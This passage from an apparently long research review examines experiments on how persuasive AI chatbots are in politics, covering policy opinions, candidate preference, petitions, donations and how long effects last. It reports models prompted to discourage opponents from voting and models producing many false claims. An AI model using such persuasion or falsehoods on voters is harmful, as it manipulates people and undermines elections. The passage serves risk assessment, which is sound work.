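Statistical power can explain why these results differ. The design of Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so it could not reliably detect a true benefit of 0.43 points. The *Science* experiments were large enough to do so. The disagreement about conversation is harder to explain, because a gain of 3 points should have shown up in the American data and didn't. GPT-4 was an older model, and its conversations may have contained less argument, but no experiment has settled whether this accounts for the difference.

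Personal data may add so little because a chatbot without it still gets information about the person from the conversation. Someone who objects that immigrants push up rents will get an answer about rents, whether or not the model was given her age and party. The small gain also suggests that people respond to arguments in broadly similar ways, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. Tailoring would help much more if arguments that persuaded one group did not persuade another.

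These experiments tested only what to say to a person already in the conversation. Campaigns also use voter data to decide whom to approach, which could matter much more.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

In the first 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot and the teacher's three-minute video also raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by about the same amount. The detailed results show increases of 15.5 percentage points after the chat and 15.7 after the video, though the main text gives roughly 13 for both.

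Campaigns rarely broadcast three-minute videos, so the second experiment used campaign-style advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It was run in March 2025 with 5,267 Americans and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of people who supported the position argued for, compared with people who watched an unrelated video.

| Position argued for | Chatbot | Advertisement |
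|---|---|---|
| Lower college fees for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| No increase in the minimum wage to $15 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Transgender people may use the restroom that matches the gender they live as | 6.0 | 9.8 |

Across the three issues, the effects of the two methods differed by 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1. On the original five-point scale, the advertisements had a slightly larger effect, by 0.059 points.

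A year later, the same research group reported a different result in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which describes two experiments with 19,145 people in total. The first, in August 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. On college fees for immigrants, the four chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. (The paper reports these as 0.203 and 0.135 "scale points", but they are shares of people.) The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot or the video within a single survey, so the 6.8-point difference is solid evidence that the chatbots were more persuasive than that video on that issue.

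The minimum-wage comparison is much weaker. A technical fault made the advertisement appear as a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used the 9.7-point estimate from the 2025 experiment instead. They reweighted it to match the new participants, which cut it to 5.9 points, and compared that with 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots' lead of 7.7 points would be 3.9 with the original estimate.

Chen and colleagues' results offer less support than one might expect for their conclusion that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised support for lower fees by 20.3 points, the same as the average for the newer models in August. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect rose from 12.5 to 13.6 points. The newer models were about as persuasive even though they wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, up from 281. The human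 persuader's effect on immigration fell from 19.1 to 13.5 points.

If the August participants were harder to persuade, as the reweighting implies for the minimum wage, the older chatbot would also have done worse with them, so matching its score would be an improvement. This reading is more favourable to the authors, but only an experiment that randomly assigns people to old or new models could test it. Among the four August models, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on both issues, at 22.4 and 15.9 points.

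The second experiment, in November 2025, brought in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 alongside Grok 4. Each of the 6,157 participants either saw the control or talked with a model that argued against the view they had just expressed. Pooled over both issues and both directions, the effects were:

| Model | Effect, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 5.1 |
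| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 3.0 |

The standard errors are large because the effects varied widely between issues and directions. Claude moved opponents of the policies 26.2 points towards support but moved supporters only 11.8 points towards opposition, and the other models showed the same imbalance. Because the two groups were different people, the imbalance could arise because the models argue better for liberal positions or because the conservatives who join Prolific are easier to persuade.

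This experiment had no advertisement group, so the claim that these newest models are more persuasive than advertisements relies on advertisement results from earlier surveys, where most people saw the message regardless of their prior view.

All of these comparisons are also between a long treatment and a short one. An advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds has room for perhaps 75 to 150 spoken words. The chatbot wrote 614 words in August and 757 in November, and the participant had to read them and reply. The result therefore doesn't show that the AI argues better, because several more minutes of a human making the case might have closed the gap. The fairest match so far is the three-minute teacher video, which tied with the chatbot. A campaign deciding what to buy may still reasonably compare one chat with one advertisement, since those are the products on offer.

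### AI against people paid to win

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used the same format for human and AI persuaders. Participants rated one of ten British policy stances, then had a text conversation with a human or an AI, without being told which. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was 132 ordinary Prolific workers. The second was the best performers from a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 persuasive conversations. The third was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The fourth group was 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in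 their careers. Everyone but the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, scale points | AI's lead, scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual persuader did better than the AI by more than chance would explain. The highest of the 318 individual estimates was 9.9 scale points, about 4 points below the AI's average in the same analysis.

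Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1 scale point, which could easily be chance. The gap between them and the AI, measured within the same round of testing, narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

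Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed worked far better. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The models' advantage seems to lie in how much they can write in the time available. The platform made that advantage larger than it might be elsewhere, because persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied, and the team disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. A real campaign volunteer can paste in a prepared paragraph. Few people will read a 294-word text message from a campaign, so a party that replaced its volunteer texters with a model might gain very little persuasion per conversation, though it could still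 save a great deal of money. An assistant on a user's own screen doesn't have to keep its messages that short, and its users are accustomed to long answers.

### Claims, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues had already suspected in 2025 that persuasion depended mainly on the amount of information. They used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 scale points of persuasion. The estimated number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across treatments.

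In 2026 the pattern held for humans as well. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. At the earlier rate of 0.30 points per claim, the 25 extra claims would have added 7.5 points, but the actual difference was 4.2, probably because later claims add less than earlier ones.

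When Chen and colleagues tested the same information prompt on American participants, however, it worked no better than a plain request to persuade, averaged over their models. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for the use of ten techniques. Conversations that relied heavily on named sources and numbers moved people no further than others. Conversations with calls to action, such as urging people to contact a representative, had much larger shifts. The shift may have prompted the call to action rather than the other way round, because a model is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has begun to agree.

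The two teams measured different things, which may explain some of the conflict, since a conversation can contain thirty factual claims without naming a source. The slowed AI in the 2026 British experiments differed from the fast one in speed and length as well as in number of claims, so that experiment can't isolate the effect of claims either. Claim density is a good explanation for why some persuaders in the British experiments were more persuasive than others, but it is not yet an established cause and may not apply to every model.

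Evaluators should try several prompts, because a tester who used only the information prompt on GPT-5 would have found barely half the effect that a plain request produced.

When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. A version of GPT-4o with web access checked the claims in the 2025 data, and its ratings again agreed well with those of professionals. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. When the team told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The reward model that made open models more persuasive also made them slightly less accurate. In the 500 conversations behind the maximal estimate, the AI made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations.

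False claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In their wider data, too, a conversation's false claims did not predict extra persuasion once they had accounted for the total number of claims. Models asked for many facts seem to run out of true ones and turn to false ones that persuade about as well. If so, a filter that caught every falsehood might leave most of the persuasive effect in place.

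People are not good at noticing when a persuader makes false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Why similar conversations give different numbers

The measured shift depends most obviously on the comparison group. In the 2026 experiments, the AI shifted views by about 13 scale points more than a neutral chat did, 8.2 more than ordinary people trying to persuade, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, all based on the same AI conversations. The first comparison tests whether the AI persuades at all. A risk assessment usually needs one of the other two, because an actor without a chatbot can still hire people or buy advertisements.

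The studies also used different control groups. Chen and colleagues showed theirs an unrelated video, the *Science* experiments used people who had no persuasive conversation, and the 2026 British experiments used an active control. An active control should, if anything, make the measured effects smaller, so it can't explain why the 2026 effects are larger than the 2025 average.

How researchers code the answers can greatly change how large an effect appears. In the March 2025 experiment, the chatbot's effects on immigration and the minimum wage were similar on the original five-point scale, at 0.476 and 0.434 points, or about 12% and 11% of the scale's range. When Chen and colleagues counted people who supported the position the chatbot argued for, the effects were 20.3 and 12.5 percentage points. This difference probably reflects participants' starting opinions. Average opinion on college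 fees, the immigration issue, was slightly below the middle of the scale, so a modest shift moved many people into support. Most participants favoured a higher minimum wage, and many of those who moved against it stopped short of opposing it.

The choice of measure also matters when researchers look only at opponents. Among people who had opposed lower fees for immigrants, the chatbot's effect on the five-point scale was larger than in the whole sample (0.545 against 0.476), since they had further to move. But the share who ended up as supporters rose by less (16.9 percentage points against 20.3). The effect on opponents will therefore look more alarming on an agreement scale and less alarming as a change in the share of supporters. The maximal estimate of 26.1 points is for opponents on an agreement scale.

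Familiarity with an issue seems to matter too, although the evidence is thinner. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 scale points among people who knew relatively little about the issue beforehand and 5.4 among those who knew more. The March 2025 chatbot raised support for lower college fees more than three times as much as support for transgender people's choice of restroom, which many Americans had probably heard debated for years. With only three issues, this could be a coincidence, but it fits Zaller's view that many survey answers rest on whatever considerations come to mind first, since a few new facts should then count for more with someone who had hardly any to begin with.

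The choice of issues therefore influences the result. For the first part of the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues picked ten stances with moderate public support, which left room for opinion to move in either direction. For the rest, they compiled 697 stances, partly from topics the polling firm YouGov had asked the public about and partly from suggestions by GPT-4o. They removed any YouGov topics that referred directly to individual people, which would have excluded politicians on a ballot.

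## Measuring effects on candidate preference, vote intention and action

If people are harder to persuade about familiar policies, they should be even harder to persuade about the main presidential candidates, whom most voters have heard a lot about. A vote also depends on many judgements. Suppose a voter gives ten issues equal weight, and a chatbot moves her 20 scale points on one of them. Her overall preference moves by 2 points, and she changes her vote only if she started within 2 points of the middle. Even 2 points may be an overestimate if Zaller is right that voters give some of their stated opinions little weight when they choose a candidate.

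Lin and colleagues measured support for candidates and for a ballot measure on scales from 0 to 100. Shortly before the November 2024 election, they tested persuasion on 501 people in Massachusetts over Question 4, a ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. Among the 193 people without extreme views, those who talked with a model arguing for "yes" ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with a model arguing for "no". The equivalent gap between people who talked with a model arguing for Trump and those who talked with one arguing for Harris was 2.9 points.

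The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the 22.7 figure leaves out people with extreme views and the presidential sample included many of them. But people with strong views on psychedelics also moved. Compared with a control group, 99 strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards "yes" and 209 strong supporters moved 5.6 points towards "no".

An evaluator who wants a value of e for a candidate election therefore has to ask about the candidates. The survey should record who participants would vote for and how likely they are to vote, since a chatbot could change either. Recording participants' actions is better still.

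### The American, Canadian and Polish experiments

The American experiment had 2,306 participants. Each rated their preference between the candidates and named either the policy issue or the personal quality that mattered most to them. They then exchanged three rounds of messages about it with a model randomly assigned to favour Harris or Trump.

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the prompt told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to use compelling arguments and analogies. It also told the model to encourage its own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. In the published peer-review file, the reviewers Nai and Vargiu worried that this produced a mixed message, since a Trump supporter could hear reasons to prefer Harris from a model that was also discouraging him from voting.

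Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 Canadian federal election, with models favouring Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and before the 2025 Polish presidential election, with models favouring Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The table gives the gap between the two groups in each country after the conversation. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard prompt.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference, scale points | Gap in stated votes, percentage points |
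|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |
| Poland, run-off | same people | not measured separately | Trzaskowski 11.4, Nawrocki 13.3 |

The American and Canadian vote totals come from asking people what they would do if the election were held that day. The Polish survey asked about both rounds of the election.

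Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris. That explanation fits the large effect on psychedelics. But the experiments also differed in their models and samples, and three elections are too few to separate familiarity from other differences between the countries. Among Americans, conversations about policy produced a gap of about 3.8 scale points, twice the 1.9 for conversations about personal qualities.

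In Poland, the effect barely changed when Lin and colleagues replaced their detailed instructions with a simple one to make the participant prefer one candidate. It also barely changed when they told the model to make arguments with broad appeal instead of personalising them. They found no significant differences in persuasiveness between the GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models in Canada, or between GPT and DeepSeek in Poland. A campaign could therefore probably get most of this effect from an ordinary model and a one-line prompt.

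Forbidding the model to use facts and evidence reduced the gap in preference from 10.0 to 4.2 scale points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In Poland, the model arguing for Nawrocki without facts moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. Lin and colleagues conclude that facts and evidence are a key part of the models' persuasiveness, but their prompt also banned rationality and critical thinking. One reviewer called it "extremely lobotomizing". The experiment shows that removing both facts and reasoning makes a chatbot less persuasive, but not how much each contributes.

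### Are the shifts net of a control group?

Everyone in the candidate experiments talked with a model that favoured one side, so the gaps in the table compare people who talked with opposing models. The effect of one model alone would be smaller than the whole gap. If the two models were equally persuasive, each would account for half the gap, or about 1.4 scale points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland.

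Halving the gaps in stated votes gives 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points in the United States and 3.1 to 6.6 in the other two countries. An e of 0.01 to 0.02 therefore seems reasonable for an election as familiar to voters as the American one, and 0.03 to 0.07 for elections like the other two. These values still come from paid participants who answered minutes after the conversation.

Lin and colleagues also report how much each group's preferences changed from the start to the end of the survey. In Canada, the model for Carney moved preferences 4.6 scale points toward him, and the model for Poilievre moved them 5.2 points the other way. In Poland, each model moved preferences 5.2 points toward its candidate. These shifts are close to half the gaps between groups, which suggests that halving the gaps is reasonable on average.

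Before-and-after changes are less reliable when they cover only one candidate's opponents. Someone who has just said she'll vote for Poilievre can't move further toward him in her next answer, so a careless click can only count as a move away. The Canadian turnout data have the same problem. Carney supporters who had put their chance of voting at 100% lowered it by an average of 1.2 points after talking with the model that urged them to vote. Their answers couldn't go any higher, so a few people answering slightly differently would be enough to lower the average.

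*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin et al.) reports that in Canada and Poland, about one in ten people who initially backed the other candidate changed their stated vote, a change of "roughly 10 percentage point". This figure compares answers before and after the dialogue. Comparison with a control group would probably have lowered it, though by an unknown amount.

The 3.9-point shift that Bailey and Torres report among likely Trump voters was also not measured against a neutral control. However, comparing the two AI groups gives a rough check on it. Their regression implies that for a firm Trump supporter, who started at about 84 on the scale, the two groups ended up 3.7 points apart. The pro-Trump model had little room to push such a person higher, so the pro-Harris model probably produced most of that gap.

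The 2.1-percentage-point rise in Harris's stated vote share did not differ significantly between the two candidates' supporters. This suggests that about one Trump supporter in 50 switched their stated vote to Harris, not the one in 25 that a reader might infer from the 3.9 figure.

Most of Harris's gain also seems to have come from people who had named neither candidate. The Trump model raised Trump's share by 1.4 percentage points, and his share ended up 2.2 points apart in the two groups, so the Harris model must have lowered it by about 0.8. The margin therefore moved by about 2.9 points. It would have moved by about 4.3 if every new Harris voter had come from Trump.

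### The accuracy gap between the two sides

Lin and colleagues checked thousands of the models' statements with an AI fact-checker and compared its ratings with those of a politically balanced group of people. Most of the statements were accurate. But Vargiu and Nai report that in all three countries, models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made substantially more inaccurate claims, even though they were instructed to stick to facts.

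When the team compared opening messages from 12 models, the case for Trump was consistently less accurate than the case for Harris, so the choice of model does not explain the gap. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the gap reflects imbalances in what the models "know". The models' training text may contain more accurate material for one side than the other, but the experiments did not test this.

The Trump model was less accurate than the Harris model but no more persuasive, and conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than conversations about personality. Accuracy was not randomly assigned, however, so a model deliberately built to make false claims might be more or less persuasive than these were.

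### Signing a real petition

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to do something that takes more effort than stating a preference for Harris in a survey. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, they had models try to persuade participants to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, proportional representation and the welfare of mother pigs. The active control group discussed subjects such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average.

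The team counted participants as having signed the petition only if they entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind it, and clicked to confirm. Compared with the control group, talking with the persuasive AI increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026, when the team used newer models and different prompts.

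The AI had smaller effects on actions that were not its main goal. In the 2025 experiment, the persuaded group gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation than the control group did. Participants could also click up to 100 times to raise more money for it, and the persuaded group made 2.3 more clicks. This difference was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded from the analysis.

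Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight strategies for getting people to act. The most successful prompt, which let the model choose among all the techniques, raised signing by 23.7 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6. Giving information about the issue came last, at 16.2 points, although it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes.

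These effects are large, but petitions are a favourable test of persuasion. Few people have loyalties that stop them from supporting trees or disabled children, and participants could sign immediately after the conversation, on the same screen. Voters have to act days or weeks after a conversation, often after hearing from the other side, and they have to choose one candidate over another.

### How much does the missing correlation show?

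Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable relationship between how much the models and prompts changed attitudes and how many signatures they produced. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the 2025 experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in 2026.

If attitudes and actions really are unrelated in this way, most AI persuasion research could be ranking models and prompts on the wrong outcome. But 15 and 8 are small numbers of points from which to estimate a correlation. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to transform the correlation r into

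**z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))**

whose standard error is roughly 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of points. The interval for z is then converted back into correlations:

| Experiment | Points | Correlation | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| 2026 | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Both combined | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |

Even the combined interval includes a correlation of 0.5, which would make attitude scores quite useful for choosing a prompt. With only eight data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the 2026 experiment could easily have missed a fairly strong relationship.

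Random error makes a real correlation look weaker still, because each effect is estimated from several hundred to a thousand people. In 2026, the test of whether signing differed between strategies gave a chi-squared statistic of 22.4, compared with about 7 expected from chance alone. Roughly a third of the variation between strategies was therefore noise, which no measure of attitudes could predict.

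The comparison between the information prompt and the other prompts is better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things, because it pools many more people. In the 2025 experiment, the information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts. Signing rose by about 12 percentage points with the information prompt and 13 with the others. A preregistered analysis in the 2026 experiment found a similar pattern. How much people said they had learned also closely tracked the effects on attitudes, but not the effects on signing.

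The finding conflicts with the 2021 review described earlier, in which messages ranked much the same on attitudes and behaviour. One possible explanation is that there was less variation to predict here, since all eight strategies worked and their effects on signing fell within 7.5 percentage points of one another. The 2021 pattern might still hold for models or messages that differ more. For now, evaluators shouldn't assume that the prompt or model with the highest attitude score is the best at getting people to act, but the evidence is too thin to say that attitude scores are useless for predicting this.

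Changing people's attitudes may still affect their behaviour. The correlation only compares persuasive conversations with one another, and on average those conversations increased both support and signing relative to the control group.

### Donations against professional canvassers

In the same 2026 paper as their experiment with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people whose job is to get others to act. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity through text conversations. Afterwards, each participant decided how much of a £1 study bonus to donate.

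| Persuader | Extra donated from each £1, compared with a neutral chat | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 pence | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 pence | 1.5 to 11.6 |

The AI's effect was 14.7 pence larger than the canvassers', with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence, because the control group had only 341 people and the canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been anything from 2 to 12 pence.

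Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. Compared with the canvassers, it raised the share of people who donated by 6.0 percentage points and the average gift among donors by 12.9 pence.

The contest suited the AI in several ways. Canvassers usually rely on their voice and presence, which they couldn't use in a text chat. Claude had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had already worked well in the petition research. Participants were donating money they had received minutes earlier, which is easier than setting up a monthly payment from a bank account.

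Even so, the experiment is useful for a threat model because it compares the AI's effect on an action with a professional baseline. It suggests that the AI's lead over humans in changing people's opinions can extend to getting people to act. It doesn't show that the lead would be three times as large for votes, since donating to Save the Children doesn't require abandoning a rival charity in the way that switching a vote requires abandoning a candidate.

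### Persuading opponents or mobilising supporters

Campaigns can gain votes by converting opponents or by getting supporters to turn out. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the attitude changes in the petition experiments came mainly from people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. This may be because people who already agree have little room to agree more, but may never have been asked to act. The team's checks suggest that the limits of the attitude scale don't fully explain the pattern.

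Converting an opponent moves the margin by two votes, twice as much as turning out a supporter, but supporters may be much easier to influence. Suppose a campaign can pay for 10,000 conversations. If it talks to the rival's supporters and 2% of them (200 people) switch sides, the margin moves by 400 votes. If it talks to its own less reliable voters and their turnout rises by 5 percentage points (500 people), the margin moves by 500 votes. The campaign would also find it easier to start conversations with its own voters. Lin and colleagues expect that getting voters to talk to a political chatbot will be a major challenge, particularly when they support the other side.

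A test that includes only opponents, or measures only policy opinions, would miss a model that is very good at getting existing supporters to act. Developers could easily conclude that such a model is harmless because it rarely changes anyone's mind.

Direct evidence on voting is weaker than the petition results. In the American experiment, each candidate's model raised that candidate's supporters' stated chance of voting by about 2 points on a 0-to-100 scale, compared with supporters who heard from the opposing candidate's model. Most supporters had little room to increase, since at least half had already put their chance at 100. Among those who started lower, the gain was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters, but the team had not originally planned to analyze this group separately.

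Results from the other two elections were less encouraging for a campaign. In Canada, neither model significantly raised the likelihood of voting among its candidate's supporters compared with the opposing model. In Poland, the standard prompt raised this likelihood by 4.4 points among Trzaskowski supporters but had no significant effect among Nawrocki supporters.

The American models also failed to discourage supporters of the other candidate from voting. After talking with a model instructed to do this, those supporters reported a chance of voting that was 0.2 to 0.4 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no change. This is mild evidence against one form of AI voter suppression. It doesn't cover lies about polling places or opening hours, because the models were instructed to rely on facts.

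### From stated votes to recorded votes

Lin and colleagues measured what people said they would do. They told participants the purpose of the experiment before election day so that it wouldn't influence the result. This was the ethical choice, but it means their data can't show whether anyone voted differently. Studies that measure petition signing or donations don't rely on self-reports, but they don't measure voting either.

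Turnout is easier to check than vote choice, because public records in the United States show whether a registered voter cast a ballot. Aggarwal's trial of digital advertising measured turnout, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite field studies of how text messages affect it. The same approach would work for a chatbot. Researchers could randomly assign registered voters to an active control or to a conversation that encourages them to vote without favouring a candidate, then look up who voted. This would also avoid the ethical problem of helping one side.

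Smaller effects take far more people to detect. If 60% of the control group votes, detecting an increase of 5 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 1,500 people in each group. Detecting an increase of 1 point takes about 38,000 in each, or somewhat fewer if the researchers adjust for past turnout. The smaller experiment would be enough to test whether the gains that less certain voters reported in the American study turn into real votes.

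The ballot is secret, so researchers can't look up which candidate a person chose. They would have to randomly assign whole neighbourhoods to receive the campaign or not and compare the official counts, which works only if the campaign reaches many of the voters there. If 1% of a neighbourhood's voters talked with a chatbot and 2% of those switched to the candidate it promoted, that candidate's share would rise by 0.02 percentage points, far too little to distinguish from ordinary differences between neighbourhoods.

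## Measuring how much of the shift survives

The persuasive effects described so far come from answers people gave within minutes of a conversation, but a campaign benefits only from the part that remains when they vote, which may be months later. In the vote formula, r (retention) is the fraction that remains. Published estimates of r for political conversations with AI range from 57% after five weeks to 14% after five to ten months. Some of that spread comes from forgetting, and some from how researchers ran the follow-up and what they asked.

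### Running a follow-up

Researchers invite everyone who finished the first survey to take a second one, including the control group, and ask the original questions in the same words. They compare the treated and control groups again and then calculate:

**retention = persuasive effect at follow-up ÷ immediate persuasive effect in the same people**

Researchers need to recontact the control group as well, because events also change opinions. Chen and colleagues ran their first experiment, on college fees for undocumented immigrants, from 19 to 24 December 2024, and recontacted participants from 22 to 27 January 2025. Donald Trump took office on 20 January. If that changed opinions on immigration, it should have changed them in the control group too, so comparing the groups removes most of its influence. A before-and-after comparison without a control group could not have separated that influence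 from forgetting.

The formula compares the same people at both times because those who return are rarely typical. Suppose half the participants are interested in politics and move 12 points, while the other half move 4, giving an average of 8. A month later, only the interested half responds, and their remaining shift is 6 points. They have kept 50% of their original shift, but dividing 6 by the full group's average of 8 gives 75%.

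In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this error by using only people who had answered both surveys. Chen and colleagues' immediate effects seem to cover everyone who finished the first survey. Those who came back were about two years older on average and more likely to be white (68% against 61%). These modest differences could raise or lower the retention figure.

Unequal dropout between groups is already a risk in the first survey, and it can grow by the second. In the same experiment, 32.1% of the control group had no follow-up answer, compared with about 34.7% of the chatbot group and 36% of those who watched the teacher's video.

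Trimming the group with the higher return rate shows how much unequal dropout could bias the estimate. To match the chatbot group's return rate, the control group would have to lose 3.8% of its returning members. Nobody knows which members to remove, so researchers calculate the effect under the two most extreme assumptions. The chatbot's effect on support for lower fees was 6.9 percentage points after five weeks. Suppose 35% of the returning control group supported the policy. The estimated effect rises to 9.5 points if everyone removed was a supporter and falls to 5.5 if no one was. It stays positive in both cases, but the share of the initial effect that remained could be anywhere from 35% to 61%, even before allowing for sampling error.

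### What remained after a month, and after ten

The table gives the main results for political opinion. Effects are in points on each study's own scale.

| Study | Persuader | Time since conversation | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, ten policy issues | GPT-4o | 1 month | | | 36% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, wider set of issues | GPT-4o | 1 month | | | 42% |
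| Lin and colleagues, American candidates | AI model | just over 1 month | | | about a third |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 weeks | 0.363 | 0.206 | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | teacher's video | 5 weeks | 0.349 | 0.196 | 56% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, ten policy issues | several AI models | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, ten policy issues | humans | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

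The 36% and 42% figures come from the preprint of the *Science* paper *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, and a reader's notes on the published version give the same range. Retention was similar for ten hand-picked issues and for a much broader set, which makes it less likely that a few unusual topics produced the result.

Chen and colleagues' 57% looks much higher, but it is a ratio of two estimated effects and is more uncertain than either one. If the errors in the two effects were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 76%, which includes the 42% and comes close to the 36%. The studies also used different models, issues and countries, so there is little reason to think Claude's arguments are more memorable than GPT-4o's.

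Vargiu and Nai give the figure of about a third for American candidate preference, and a referee gives the same figure in the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. If stated votes fade at the same rate as preferences, the e of 0.01 to 0.02 estimated earlier for an American presidential election shrinks to between 0.003 and 0.007 after a month. A thousand conversations would then leave three to seven extra votes, before accounting for any field discount or opposing campaign. The supplement to the paper by Lin and colleagues lists follow-up methods only for the American experiment, so the much larger Canadian and Polish effects appear to have no retention figure.

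The longest follow-up took place in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted everyone from the policy conversations. More than two-thirds (2,782 people) rated the same statements again, most of them after about ten months. The AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 scale points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, so retention could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%. The human persuaders' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

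Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister this follow-up, which left them more freedom in analysing it. But return rates did not differ between the AI and human groups, and the AI's lead remained when the team reweighted the data and bounded the effect of dropout.

Among the people who came back, that lead had shrunk from 5.6 points immediately after the conversation to 1.5 points months later.

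The AI's effects lasted at least as well as the human ones. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect otherwise, because people who receive long, rapid messages have less chance to think of counterarguments, and opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster. Chen and colleagues' results agree with Hackenburg's: the teacher's video, which viewers couldn't respond to, kept as much of its effect as the chatbot did.

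### How the choice of outcome changes retention

Chen and colleagues' 57% describes the average of three statements on a five-point scale. They also counted the share of people who supported each statement, and those effects shrank by more:

| Chatbot's effect on | Immediately | After five weeks | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three statements, scale points | 0.363 | 0.206 | 57% |
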